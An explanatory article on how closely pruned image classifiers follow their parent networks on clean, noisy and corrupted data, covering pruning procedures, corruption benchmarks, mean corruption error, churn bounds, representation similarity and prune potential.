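# How closely pruned neural networks follow their parents on corrupted and shifted data, and what that means for trusting them

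## Pruning, parent networks and tests on corrupted images

Pruning makes a trained neural network smaller by deleting some of its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. Engineers prune because a large network needs too much memory, time and power for a phone or a small robot. The original network is called the parent network, and the share of its weights that they delete is the prune ratio. For small image classifiers, the prune ratio often exceeds 80%, and the pruned network still labels test images about as accurately as its parent.

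Those test images usually come from the same collection as the training images, but fog, snow, a shaking mount or a dirty lens can also affect the images from a camera in use. In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) examined whether users can trust a pruned network on data unlike the test set if it matches its parent on the test set. They applied a widely used pruning procedure and found that pruned networks resemble their parents but can still lose more accuracy than their parents on corrupted images.

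### The prune-and-retrain loop

Their procedure has five steps.

1. **Train.** Start from random weights and train the full network to completion. This is the parent.
2. **Rank.** Give every weight, or every group of weights, a score for how much it seems to matter.
3. **Mask.** Make a list with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to delete, with the zeros going to the lowest scores. Multiplying the weights by this mask switches the deleted ones off.
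4. **Retrain.** Train the surviving weights again to recover the lost accuracy, while the deleted ones stay at zero.
5. **Repeat** from step 2 on the smaller network.

Each round removes a fixed share of the remaining weights. Three rounds that each remove half leave 12.5% of the original weights, a prune ratio of 87.5%.

Liebenwein and colleagues retrain the network after every cut by repeating the whole original training schedule. For ResNet20, a small image classifier with 20 layers, that means 182 passes over the training images, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) that starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold after passes 91 and 136. The surviving weights can therefore end up some distance from their values in the parent. Retraining also trains the network to match the correct labels, and no step compares its outputs with the parent's, so any remaining resemblance to the parent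 is a by-product.

*A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021) compares several pruning schedules. Fine-tuning prunes once after training, then trains a little more. Gradual pruning removes weights during training. Weight rewinding resets the surviving weights to values from early in training before each new run. Learning-rate rewinding restarts only the learning-rate schedule and leaves the weights as they are, which is in effect what the loop above does. Some methods instead search for a good subnetwork inside a network with random, untrained weights. The choice of schedule affects accuracy on corrupted images, so a description of a pruned model should include how it was pruned.

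### What to remove and how to rank it

Weight pruning deletes individual weights anywhere in the network, while filter pruning deletes whole filters, the small grids of weights that an image network slides across a picture to detect a pattern. Filter pruning leaves a smaller network of the usual kind, which runs faster on any device. Weight pruning leaves scattered zeros, which do little to speed up the network on ordinary hardware without special libraries.

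Liebenwein and colleagues tested two ranking rules for each type of pruning. Two of the four rules use only the weights, and the other two also use activations, the values the network computes as it processes an image.

| Rule | Removes | Score | Needs sample images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight thresholding | Single weights | Absolute size of the weight | No |
| SiPP | Single weights | Largest relative contribution of weight times activation | Yes |
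| Filter thresholding | Filters | Filter norm: the sum of the absolute sizes of its weights | No |
| PFP | Filters | Largest relative effect on any unit of the next layer | Yes |

Weight size is a crude guide, since a large weight does nothing if the signal reaching it is always near zero. Baykal, Liebenwein and colleagues (2019), in *SiPPing Neural Networks*, therefore pass a small batch of images through the network and score each weight by its largest share of the total signal into its unit. With weights and activations that are all positive, the score of weight *j* is

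$$s_j = \max_{x \in S} \frac{w_j\, a_j(x)}{\sum_k w_k\, a_k(x)}$$

where *S* is the batch, *w* a weight and *a*(*x*) the activation it multiplies on image *x*. (In an image network the maximum also runs over the positions at which the filter is applied.)

A unit might have two incoming weights, 0.9 and 0.3. On one image, the first receives an activation of 0.1 and the second an activation of 2, so they contribute 0.09 and 0.60, or 13% and 87% of the total. Weight thresholding would delete the 0.3 first. SiPP scores each weight by its maximum share across the batch, so it would delete the 0.9 first unless that weight contributed a large share on at least one other image.

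PFP applies the same idea to filters. Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2019), in *Provable Filter Pruning for Efficient Neural Networks*, score each filter by the largest share it contributes to any unit in the next layer across the sample images. They then keep filters at random, with probability proportional to that score, and use their error bounds to decide how many filters each layer can lose. Filter thresholding, as the 2021 experiments used it, removes the same share of filters from every layer, while the two weight rules rank all the network's weights in one list.

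SiPP and PFP have proofs that, with high probability, a pruned network's output will stay within a chosen relative error of the original's. The proofs cover only new inputs from the same distribution as the sample batch, so they don't establish that the network can be trusted on shifted data. If the batch has no foggy images, a weight that matters only in fog can get a low score and be pruned. Retraining after pruning also changes the weights that the proof was about.

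### The result that makes pruning attractive

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Liebenwein and colleagues trained a ResNet20 on it that mislabels 8.60% of the test images. After weight thresholding removed 84.92% of the network's weights, the error was 0.02 percentage points lower. After SiPP removed the same share, it was 0.08 points lower. Filters were harder to remove. Filter thresholding reached a prune ratio of 52% and PFP reached 45% before accuracy fell by more than half a percentage point. Liebenwein and colleagues call the highest ratio within such a tolerance the prune potential, and it can be much lower on corrupted images. Larger networks could lose a greater share of their weights. A VGG16, an older and much larger design, lost 98% of its weights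 while its error fell by a full percentage point.

The similar error rates suggest that the deleted weights are redundant, but they don't show whether the two networks get the same images wrong. An error of 8.60% on 10,000 images is 860 mistakes, and a drop of 0.02 points leaves 858. Those 858 could be mostly images the parent also got wrong, or the pruned network could have fixed a few hundred old mistakes and made nearly as many new ones. The error rates also cover only clean, well-lit photographs from the original collection.

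### Distribution shift and the corruption benchmarks

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The kind that matters most here is covariate shift, which *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes as a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs, while P(Y|X), the distribution of labels given an input, stays fixed. For example, fog changes a photo of a dog, but the correct label is still "dog".

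To measure how classifiers cope with it, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took existing test images and damaged them by algorithm. They used 15 corruptions in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
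- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, from barely visible to severe, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the test set. CIFAR-10-C applies them to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and ImageNet-C applies them to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of methods that adjust a model while it runs, still treats both benchmarks as standard.

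Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to use the corrupted images only for testing, not for training. Otherwise, a network could score well just because it had been trained on the test images. They supply four further corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning methods.

Pruning studies also use three other test sets. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) introduced the set now called CIFAR-10.1, about 2,000 new photographs chosen with CIFAR-10's original procedure. Even with this tiny shift, the accuracy of VGG and ResNet classifiers fell from about 93% to about 85%. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) collected 50,000 photographs of objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, and performance on them was 40–45% lower than on other benchmarks. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object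 Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied the 15 corruptions to the Pascal VOC photographs. The resulting set, which pruning researchers call VOC-C, tests whether networks can find where objects are, not just name one object per picture.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) extended the experiment with new photographs to ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 11–14%, but the models ranked in almost exactly the same order on the new test set as on the old one. Ordinary test accuracy is therefore a decent guide for choosing between two unrelated models, even under a mild shift. It is little help in choosing between a pruned network and its parent, because the engineer has pruned up to the point where their test accuracies are equal.

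Michaelis and colleagues found that object detectors that improved on artificially corrupted images also improved in real rain and snow, which is encouraging evidence that artificial corruptions can stand in for real ones. The benchmark's age is a more serious limit. Li and colleagues showed that most ImageNet-C corruptions are now familiar to models trained on huge collections of web images, because the web is full of blurred and heavily compressed pictures, so ImageNet-C hardly tests how these models handle a shift. This objection is much weaker for the experiments on pruned ResNets, because those networks train only on the clean images of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

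All these benchmarks measure average performance on corruption that isn't designed for a particular network. Inputs that an attacker designs to fool a particular network are a different test, and the evidence on how pruned networks handle them is mixed. Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, found conflicting experimental results, and Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, still described the research as equivocal.

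### Mean corruption error

The simplest score on CIFAR-10-C is corruption accuracy, the plain average over the corrupted images. Its weakness is that some corruptions are much harder than others, so the hard ones dominate any change in the average. Hendrycks and Dietterich correct for this by dividing by the errors of a fixed baseline network. If *E* is the error rate of the tested network on corruption *c* at severity *s*, its corruption error is

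$$\mathrm{CE}_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{baseline}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this figure over the 15 corruptions. Lower is better, and 100 means as many errors as the baseline.

Suppose there are only two corruptions, noise and fog, and the baseline is the parent. On noise, the parent's error rates at the five severities are 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%, which add up to 100. The pruned network's are 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36%, which add up to 120, so its corruption error is 120/100, or 120%. On fog, the parent's rates add up to 60 and the pruned network's to 54, for a corruption error of 90%. The mCE is the average of the two, 105%. A reader who saw only this average would conclude that pruning did slight harm everywhere, when it actually raised error by 20% on noise and lowered it by 10% on fog.

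The meaning of an mCE score depends on the baseline. Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet, an early image network, and noted that any baseline would do. *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, by Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025), used the uncompressed version of each model, which is more useful for pruning because a score of 100 then means parity with the original. Their MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones, scored 105.1 on CIFAR-10-C after pruning with a target ratio of 50%, and 99.9 on the 100-class version. Both papers happen to report an mCE of 76.7 for a ResNet-50, but the two figures are not comparable, because the first paper measured an ordinary network against AlexNet and the second measured a pruned, clustered and quantized network (the last two steps store its weights more coarsely) against its own original.

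A low mCE can also come from better accuracy in general. The compressed ResNet-50 of Da Silva and colleagues labelled 92.7% of clean images correctly, against 88% for the original, so some of its gain on corrupted images probably comes from that higher accuracy. To account for this effect, Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing and so measures how steeply accuracy falls. Their ordinary ResNet-50 scores 105 on this measure because it loses slightly more accuracy than AlexNet when images are corrupted, even though it makes far fewer mistakes on those images.

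Comparisons between papers also need to account for corruption severity. Liebenwein and colleagues tested only at severity 3, whereas mCE adds up errors across all five levels, so a two-point drop in one paper and a two-point rise in another may not conflict.

### Three questions to keep apart

Agreement between a pruned network and its parent is the share of inputs on which both predict the same label, whether or not that label is correct. Engineers can measure it without knowing the correct labels, so they can use raw footage from the street.

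A pruned network can be as accurate as its parent and still label many images differently. If each network mislabels 20 of 100 foggy images, both are 80% accurate. They agree on all 100 images if they give the same wrong labels to the same 20, but on only 60 if their mistakes fall on different images.

A pruned network can give the same label as its parent but with different confidence. Classifiers attach a confidence score to each prediction, and many systems send an image to a person when the score is below a fixed level, say 0.90. Suppose the parent mislabels a foggy image with a score of 0.85, and a person catches the mistake. If the pruned network gives the same wrong label with a score of 0.95, agreement and accuracy are unchanged, but the system no longer sends the image to a person.

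## How close a pruned network stays to its parent on noisy and corrupted images

A pruned network inherits its surviving weights from its parent, so it ought to respond to a noisy or foggy picture much as the parent does. Liebenwein and colleagues tested that expectation on CIFAR-10 networks. Their pruned networks stayed closer to their parents than an unpruned network of the same architecture trained from different random weights did. They measured closeness by comparing the networks' labels, the scores behind those labels, and the pixels from which each network can still recognise a picture.

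### Label agreement and churn

Write *f*(*x*) for the parent's list of class scores on image *x*, and *g*(*x*) for the pruned network's. Agreement is then

$$\text{agreement}(f,g) = \Pr_x\left[\arg\max f(x) = \arg\max g(x)\right]$$

where arg max picks out the class with the highest score. Researchers who study model updates usually quote the opposite figure, the share of inputs on which the two labels differ, and call it churn. An agreement of 93% is a churn of 7%.

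The error rates of the two networks set a floor and a ceiling for churn. Every image that at least one network gets wrong falls into one of four groups:

- *H*, harmful flips: the parent is right and the pruned network is wrong
- *R*, repairs: the parent is wrong and the pruned network is right
- *D*: both are wrong, with different labels
- *S*: both are wrong, with the same label

If each letter stands for a share of the test set, churn is *H* + *R* + *D*. The parent's error is *R* + *D* + *S* and the pruned network's is *H* + *D* + *S*. The difference between the errors is therefore the difference between *H* and *R*, while their sum counts every disagreement at least once. This gives

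$$|E_{\text{pruned}} - E_{\text{parent}}| \;\le\; \text{churn} \;\le\; E_{\text{pruned}} + E_{\text{parent}}$$

*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) proves an upper limit on how often two classifiers can disagree, given their accuracies. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the upper and lower limits with two classifiers that are 90% and 91% accurate, which can disagree on 1% to 19% of inputs.

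The ResNet20 from the previous section has an error of 8.6%. If its pruned version has the same error, the two can disagree on anywhere from none of the 10,000 test images to 1,720 of them, or 17.2%. If corruption raises their errors to 35% and 36%, they can disagree on anywhere from 1% to 71% of the images. That range is about four times as wide, even though the accuracies differ by only one point.

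High agreement on clean images is less impressive than it sounds. By the same sum, two networks with errors of 8.6% must agree on at least 82.8% of the images, however little they have in common. With errors of 35% and 36%, the minimum falls to 29%. An agreement figure should therefore be compared with a baseline, usually the agreement between separately trained networks.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured that baseline on clean images by training a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 five times. The networks averaged 91.7% accuracy, and pairs of them disagreed on 8.0% of the test images. If their mistakes had fallen on images at random, they would have disagreed on more than 15%, so even networks trained separately make many of the same mistakes, presumably because some images are hard for all of them. Disagreement was more common on images the networks got wrong, but it also occurred on images they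 got right.

They also checked how much of the churn comes from chance events in training. Giving every run the same starting weights cut it to 5.7%. Also fixing the order of the training images removed it entirely on ordinary processors, but 3.7% remained on graphics processors, where the arithmetic varies slightly from run to run. A pruned network goes through a long retraining, usually on graphics processors, so some of its disagreements with its parent would probably arise even without pruning.

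### Distance between the scores

Agreement treats a narrow change of mind and a complete reversal alike. The second measure compares the full lists of scores after softmax, the final step that turns a network's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. For each image, Liebenwein and colleagues take the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists, and then average over images:

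$$d(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\lVert f(x) - g(x)\rVert_2\,\right]$$

The distance is 0 for identical scores and about 1.41 when each network puts all its confidence in a different class.

Suppose there are three classes, cat, dog and truck. The parent's scores are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the pruned network's are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. Both networks predict "cat", but the distance between their scores is 0.28. On another image, the parent's scores are 0.51, 0.49 and 0, and the pruned network's are 0.49, 0.51 and 0. The parent predicts "cat" and the pruned network predicts "dog", although the distance is only 0.03.

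The two measures are linked by the margin, the gap between a network's scores for its first and second choices. A label can change only if the distance between the two networks' scores on that image is at least the parent's margin divided by √2. If the parent gives "cat" 0.90 and its second choice 0.05, the margin is 0.85, and the label can't change if the distance is below 0.60. A small average distance therefore makes label changes unlikely where the parent is confident, but it reveals little about images where the margin is small. Noise and fog tend to increase the number of such images.

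To test whether churn might come only from such near ties, Bhojanapalli and colleagues computed a softer version that divides each list of scores by its largest entry before comparing them. For their ResNet-32s, this softer churn was 9.2%, slightly more than the ordinary churn of 8.0%. They concluded that the networks' scores really differ and that near ties don't explain the churn.

### Which pixels are enough

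Two networks can also give the same answer for different reasons. One might recognise a ship by its hull and another by the blue water around it, and they would disagree once the ship was in dry dock. To detect such differences, the third measure tests how little of a picture each network needs to give its answer.

For a network *f* and an image *x* with *n* pixels, the aim is to find a mask *m*, a list of ones and zeros that keeps some pixels and blanks the rest, that changes the output as little as possible:

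$$m = \underset{\lVert m\rVert_0 \,\le\, (1-B)\,n}{\arg\min}\; \lVert f(x) - f(m \odot x)\rVert$$

Here *B* is the share of pixels to blank, the expression under "arg min" limits how many pixels may stay, and ⊙ multiplies each pixel by its one or zero. Liebenwein and colleagues set *B* to 90%. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, so about 102 remain.

Nobody can try every set of 102 pixels, because there are far too many. They instead use BackSelect, a greedy procedure from earlier work by their co-author Brandon Carter:

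1. Start with the whole image and the class that the network predicts for it.
2. Blank each remaining pixel in turn and see how far the network's confidence in that class drops.
3. Permanently blank the pixel whose loss does the least damage.
4. Repeat from step 2. The order of removal ranks the pixels from least to most important, and the last 10% to go are the informative ones.

"Greedy" means that the procedure takes the best single step each time and never goes back. It can miss a better set of pixels, for example when either of two pixels could replace the other but the network needs at least one of them. It also takes a lot of computation, roughly 525,000 runs of the network for a single CIFAR-10 image if carried out literally.

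After finding 102 informative pixels for each network, the researchers show each network the other's pixels and record its confidence in the true class. If the pruned network can classify a ship from the parent's pixels, the two networks probably rely on similar evidence.

A failure is harder to interpret than a success. An image with 90% of its pixels blanked is unlike anything in the training set, so a network may do poorly on it for reasons unrelated to its parent. And because the score is confidence in the true class, a network that is simply less accurate will also score lower.

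### What Liebenwein and colleagues found

For the label and score comparisons, the researchers took 1,000 random CIFAR-10 test images and added a uniformly random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value. They drew fresh noise 100 times, averaged the results, and repeated this for several values of ε. The noise was mild enough that a person could recognise the images as easily as before. They tested six architectures: three ResNets with 20, 56 and 110 layers, a VGG16, a DenseNet22 and a WRN16-8, which has fewer but wider layers. They pruned each one using the two weight rules and the two filter rules described in the previous section.

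In all six architectures, the pruned networks predicted the same labels as their parents more often than a separately trained network did, and their softmax scores were also closer to the parents'. Both similarities decreased as the prune ratio rose. Liebenwein and colleagues infer that a pruned network's decision boundaries, where its answer changes from one class to another, stay near its parent's, and that retraining preserves part of what the parent had learned.

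The pixel test used 2,000 test images and seven networks of each type: the parent, five pruned versions with rising prune ratios, and the separately trained network. Every network was tested on every other network's pixels. The pruned networks made confident predictions from the parent's pixels, but the separately trained network did not. The parent also made confident predictions from the pruned networks' pixels. Weight-pruned networks were more confident on the parent's pixels than filter-pruned networks were.

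A ResNet20 with 98% of its weights removed failed the pixel test. The pixels that were informative for this network were of no use to any of the others. But a ResNet20 can lose only about 85% of its weights while keeping its accuracy on clean images, so an ordinary accuracy test would already have ruled this network out. The pixel test would be more useful as a warning if it failed while clean accuracy still looked fine, and the ResNet20 results don't contain a clear case of that.

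They then repeated the pixel test on CIFAR-10-C images with mixed corruptions, using ResNet20 and VGG16 networks pruned by weight thresholding or filter thresholding. Again, the pruned networks generally had more in common with their parents than the separately trained network did.

A pruned network can be closer to its parent than a separately trained network is and still disagree with the parent often. If the separately trained network disagrees with the parent on 35% of the images in some noisy set and the pruned network disagrees on 25%, replacing the parent with the pruned network still changes a quarter of the answers. A drone operator would care about that 25%, and the comparison with a separately trained network doesn't bound it.

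The label comparison also covers only one kind of damage. Uniform noise changes each pixel independently, whereas blur, fog and JPEG compression change neighbouring pixels together. Liebenwein and colleagues used the CIFAR-10-C corruptions for the pixel test and for measuring accuracy, but did not count matching labels on them. Their results suggest that a pruned network would probably agree with its parent on foggy images more than a separately trained network would, but they don't show the share of foggy images on which the pruned network and its parent differ. The 100 noise draws reuse the same 1,000 photographs, so they help less with this than their number suggests.

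### Conflicting evidence from clean images

Some pruned networks agree with their parent hardly more often than a separately trained network does, even on clean images. In *Model Preserving Compression for Neural Networks*, Chee, Damle and colleagues (2021) removed the channels (the outputs of whole filters) with the smallest weights from a CIFAR-10 VGG16 until it needed half as much arithmetic, then retrained it for 200 passes over the data. The pruned network was as accurate as its parent, at about 93.6%, and agreed with it on 93.15% of the test images. A separately trained VGG16 agreed with the parent on 93.02%. A network pruned by removing channels at random agreed with the parent about as often.

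Chee and colleagues blame the retraining. In their view, long retraining, especially at a high learning rate, in effect trains a new, smaller network that starts from the old one's weights. A later section covers the compression method they designed, which needs much less retraining.

This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fully account for the conflict. Liebenwein and colleagues retrained their VGG16 for 300 passes through the training data after every cut, starting again from the full learning rate, and still found it closer to its parent than a separately trained network was. The type of pruning may explain part of the difference, since they also found that filter pruning preserves less of the parent's behaviour than weight pruning does. Retraining seems to preserve the parent's behaviour only in some cases, so an engineer has to measure agreement for the particular network.

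Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, separates the effect of pruning from that of retraining with a control that the earlier experiments lack. The parent is DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Vision transformers split a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another. Zhang pruned the parent with Wanda, a rule that removes the weights with the smallest product of weight size and input activation, and then retrained it for two passes over the training data. The control is the parent retrained for the same two passes without pruning.

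The control, which was trained further without pruning, agreed with the original on only 90.0% of the images. Networks with 30% and 50% of their weights removed agreed on 90.6% and 90.4%, so pruning up to 50% added nothing to the disagreement caused by further training. Agreement fell to 87.8% at 70% pruning and 65.1% at 90%. A control trained at a tenth of the learning rate agreed with the original on 93.6%, which supports the suspicion that high learning rates increase disagreement.

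In the same control, extra training without any pruning raised the average confidence from 0.78 to 0.89 but left most labels unchanged. A softmax distance would therefore register a change on many images that kept their labels.

These studies report accuracy as well as agreement, so each measured churn can be placed between its floor and ceiling. Chee and colleagues also measured ThiNet, AMC and CP, three published filter-pruning methods, on an ImageNet VGG16.

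| Pair of networks | Source | Lowest possible churn | Highest possible churn | Measured churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet-32s, separately trained (CIFAR-10) | Bhojanapalli and colleagues | about 0% | 16.7% | 8.0% |
| Two VGG16s, separately trained (CIFAR-10) | Chee and colleagues | 0.1% | 12.9% | 7.0% |
| VGG16 and its channel-pruned version (CIFAR-10) | Chee and colleagues | 0.0% | 12.9% | 6.9% |
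| VGG16 and its ThiNet version (ImageNet) | Chee and colleagues | 0.9% | 65.9% | 29.9% |
| VGG16 and its AMC version (ImageNet) | Chee and colleagues | 0.7% | 58.4% | 24.0% |
| VGG16 and its CP version (ImageNet) | Chee and colleagues | 2.7% | 60.9% | 21.5% |
| DeiT-III and the retrained, unpruned control (ImageNet) | Zhang | 2.1% | 34.7% | 10.0% |
| DeiT-III and its 70% pruned version (ImageNet) | Zhang | 3.3% | 35.9% | 12.2% |
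| DeiT-III and its 90% pruned version (ImageNet) | Zhang | 22.2% | 54.8% | 34.9% |

(The limits follow from the published accuracies. Zhang measured accuracy on 50,000 images and agreement on 5,000 of them, so the limits for DeiT-III are approximate.)

The ImageNet VGG16 rows are the most striking. The AMC version lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, and most engineers would call it equivalent to the original, yet its predictions differ from the original's on nearly a quarter of the images. With 1,000 classes, some of those changes will be between two wrong labels or two similar breeds of dog, so the practical harm may be smaller than it appears. These results are for clean images, however. ImageNet is harder than CIFAR-10, which leaves more room for disagreement, and corruption makes any dataset harder.

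### Disagreement on shifted data

Direct counts of disagreement on shifted data are easier to find for quantization, which keeps all the weights but stores them with fewer digits, than for pruning. Hu and Ma (2022), in *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, compared quantized models with their originals on 42 shifted test sets. The study covers images and text, eight architectures, and both artificial and natural shifts. The quantized models disagreed with their originals more often on shifted data than on ordinary test data. Models trained with quantization in mind were more stable than those trained in the standard way, on adversarial examples, or on blends of training images.

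The first finding is expected, because errors rise under a shift and the upper limit on churn rises with them. It probably also holds for pruned networks. If anything, pruning followed by full retraining gives the weights more opportunity to move away from the original than rounding does. But this is an argument by analogy, and the size of the increase could be quite different for pruned networks.

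Experiments on pruned networks with shifted data mostly compare accuracy. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), for example, Hooker, Courville and colleagues divided the pruned network's accuracy on each ImageNet-C corruption by the unpruned network's, and found that heavier pruning made the network more sensitive to the corruptions. Comparing accuracies gives only a minimum for churn, the share of inputs on which the two networks' answers differ. If a pruned network scores 60% on foggy images and its parent scores 62%, their answers differ on at least 2% of the images and could differ on as many as 78%.

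### Comparing the insides of the networks

Researchers can also compare a pruned network with its parent by looking at the activations inside them. They show both networks the same *n* images and record one layer's activations from each network in a table, with a row for every image and a column for every unit. This table is called the layer's representation of the images. The columns of the two tables may not match up, so the usual measures compare the tables' overall patterns.

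The most common measure is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. For each network, it first computes how similar every pair of images looks to that layer, which gives an *n* × *n* table *K* of similarities. After centring both tables around their averages, it compares them:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K_1,K_2) = \frac{\langle K_1, K_2\rangle_F}{\lVert K_1\rVert_F\,\lVert K_2\rVert_F}$$

The numerator multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator scales the sum to lie between 0 and 1. CKA will be high if both networks treat cats and dogs as similar and trucks as very different from both.

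An older measure, SVCCA, first discards the directions in which each network's activations vary least, keeping enough directions to account for 99% of the variance. It then finds the combinations of units in one network that correlate best with combinations in the other, and averages the correlations.

Ansuini, Medvet and colleagues, in *Investigating Similarity Metrics for Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied several such measures to pruned image networks and got different answers. They removed 20% of the remaining weights in each of 20 rounds, until about 98.5% were gone, and retrained after each round much as Liebenwein and colleagues did. SVCCA showed the most change in the middle layers. Some of the newer measures showed that similarity to the parent was stable from layer to layer, as if pruning had changed the representations little. The researchers concluded that the results "depend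 critically on the similarity measure used".

One likely reason SVCCA and CKA disagree is that they weight the activations differently. SVCCA's plain average gives faint and dominant patterns equal weight, while CKA depends mostly on the strongest activations. A pruned network could keep the main patterns and lose many faint ones, which would lower its SVCCA score more than its CKA score. The faint patterns may also affect how the network handles foggy images.

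High internal similarity also doesn't guarantee similar answers. In *The Triangle of Similarity*, Sirikova and Chan (2026) deleted the smallest weights from a range of image models without retraining them, then measured CKA and accuracy on 2,000 photographs from ImageNetV2, a newly collected image set that differs slightly from ImageNet. After they removed 40% of the weights, CKA between a model and its pruned version was often still above 0.8, but accuracy had fallen much more steeply, especially in vision transformers.

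They also mixed the weights of each original network with those of its pruned version in varying proportions and measured the accuracy of the blends. For vision transformers at 40%, accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points while CKA stayed above 0.7. Retraining would normally repair much of this damage, so these numbers don't apply to finished pruned networks, but they do show that CKA is too insensitive to replace a count of matching labels.

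CKA gives a perfect score to two layers whose activations differ only by a rotation. But the next layer will compute something different from the rotated activations unless its weights are rotated to match.

Internal patterns are better for identifying a network's parent. *FNF* (2026) presents a method for detecting whether one language model is a disguised copy of another by comparing which groups of units tend to be active together. The method could still match LLaMA2-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, to copies that had half their parameters removed by four different pruning methods. This parallels the finding that a pruned image network resembles its parent more than it resembles an unrelated network. In both cases, a pruned model can be recognisable as a descendant of the original and still give many different answers.

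Pictures of a network's internals are even weaker evidence. In *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, Kumar (2025) removed 95% of the weights from a tiny network that tells handwritten fours from nines. A map of the pixels that most influenced its answer looked almost the same as before, and so did a plot of its hidden activations. But the comparison relies on visual inspection of a few examples from a very easy task. Kumar also added noise to the digits, but only to compare networks of different sizes, not a pruned network with its parent.

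Zhang's retrained control also matters for comparing the networks' internals. One measurement was how well individual units near the output separate one class from the rest, from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. The original DeiT-III scored 0.853, the 70% pruned version scored 0.791, and the control, which was retrained without losing any weights, scored 0.773. On most of the measures of units, learned features and pixel maps, the extra training alone had at least as large an effect as pruning to 70%. Anyone comparing only the parent and the retrained pruned network would attribute all of these differences to pruning.

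Zhang also traced pruning damage to particular weights. For each of 100 classes, he found a small set of units in the parent that was enough to reproduce its decisions about that class. He then pruned the parent to 70% without retraining and restored only the deleted weights that connected units within that set. This reversed 93% of the damage, measured by the drop in the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%. For the American alligator class, accuracy fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% when the weights within the set were restored. So, at least before retraining, the pruned network still depends on the parent's pathways and fails where pruning has broken them.

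Zhang also disturbed the networks internally by replacing the activations of a random 10% of units with their averages. The original DeiT-III kept 76% of its accuracy and the retrained control kept 74%. The 70% pruned version kept only 50%, although it had given the same label as the original on 87.8% of clean images before the disturbance. This shows that two networks can agree on most clean images but respond very differently when disturbed, though disabling units is not the same as corrupting an image.

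## How far a network can be pruned before its accuracy on corrupted images falls

Engineers usually stop pruning when accuracy on clean test images starts to fall. Liebenwein and colleagues found that for most of their networks, accuracy on corrupted images had already fallen by that point. They could remove about 85% of a ResNet20's weights before its clean accuracy fell. For corrupted images, the limit averaged 67% over a set of corruptions and was close to zero under some kinds of noise.

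### Prune potential and excess error

They call this limit the prune potential. Write *E*ᵣ(*D*) for the error, in percent, of a network with prune ratio *r* on images from a distribution *D*, so that *E*₀(*D*) is the parent's error. Then

$$P(D) = \max\{\, r : E_r(D) - E_0(D) \le \delta \,\}$$

where δ is a tolerance, which they set to half a percentage point. They also tried tolerances from 0 to 5 points on a ResNet20. The prune potentials themselves changed, but they still varied widely from one corruption to another. The parent always passes its own test, so the lowest possible value is 0%, which means that every pruned version they tested was over the tolerance, however lightly pruned.

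Excess error measures how much a network loses when the images change. If *D* is the ordinary test data and *D*′ the shifted data, it is

$$e_r = E_r(D') - E_r(D)$$

Every network has some excess error, because corrupted images are harder. To see the effect of pruning, subtract the parent's excess error from the pruned network's:

$$e_r - e_0 = [E_r(D') - E_0(D')] - [E_r(D) - E_0(D)]$$

This extra excess error is the error that pruning adds on corrupted images minus the error it adds on clean ones. If it were zero at every prune ratio, an engineer could tell from clean test results how much error pruning adds on corrupted images.

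Here is an invented example, with all errors in percent:

| Prune ratio | Clean error | Corrupted error | Excess error | Extra excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (parent) | 8.0 | 25.0 | 17.0 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 7.8 | 25.3 | 17.5 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 8.0 | 26.1 | 18.1 | 1.1 |
| 85% | 8.4 | 27.2 | 18.8 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 10.0 | 31.0 | 21.0 | 4.0 |

The error is allowed to rise to 8.5% on clean images and 25.5% on corrupted ones, which gives prune potentials of 85% and 50% respectively. An engineer who saw only the clean results would prune to 85% and expect accuracy to fall by 0.4 points. On corrupted images it would fall by 2.2 points. The 1.8-point difference is the extra excess error, which can't be seen from the clean results alone.

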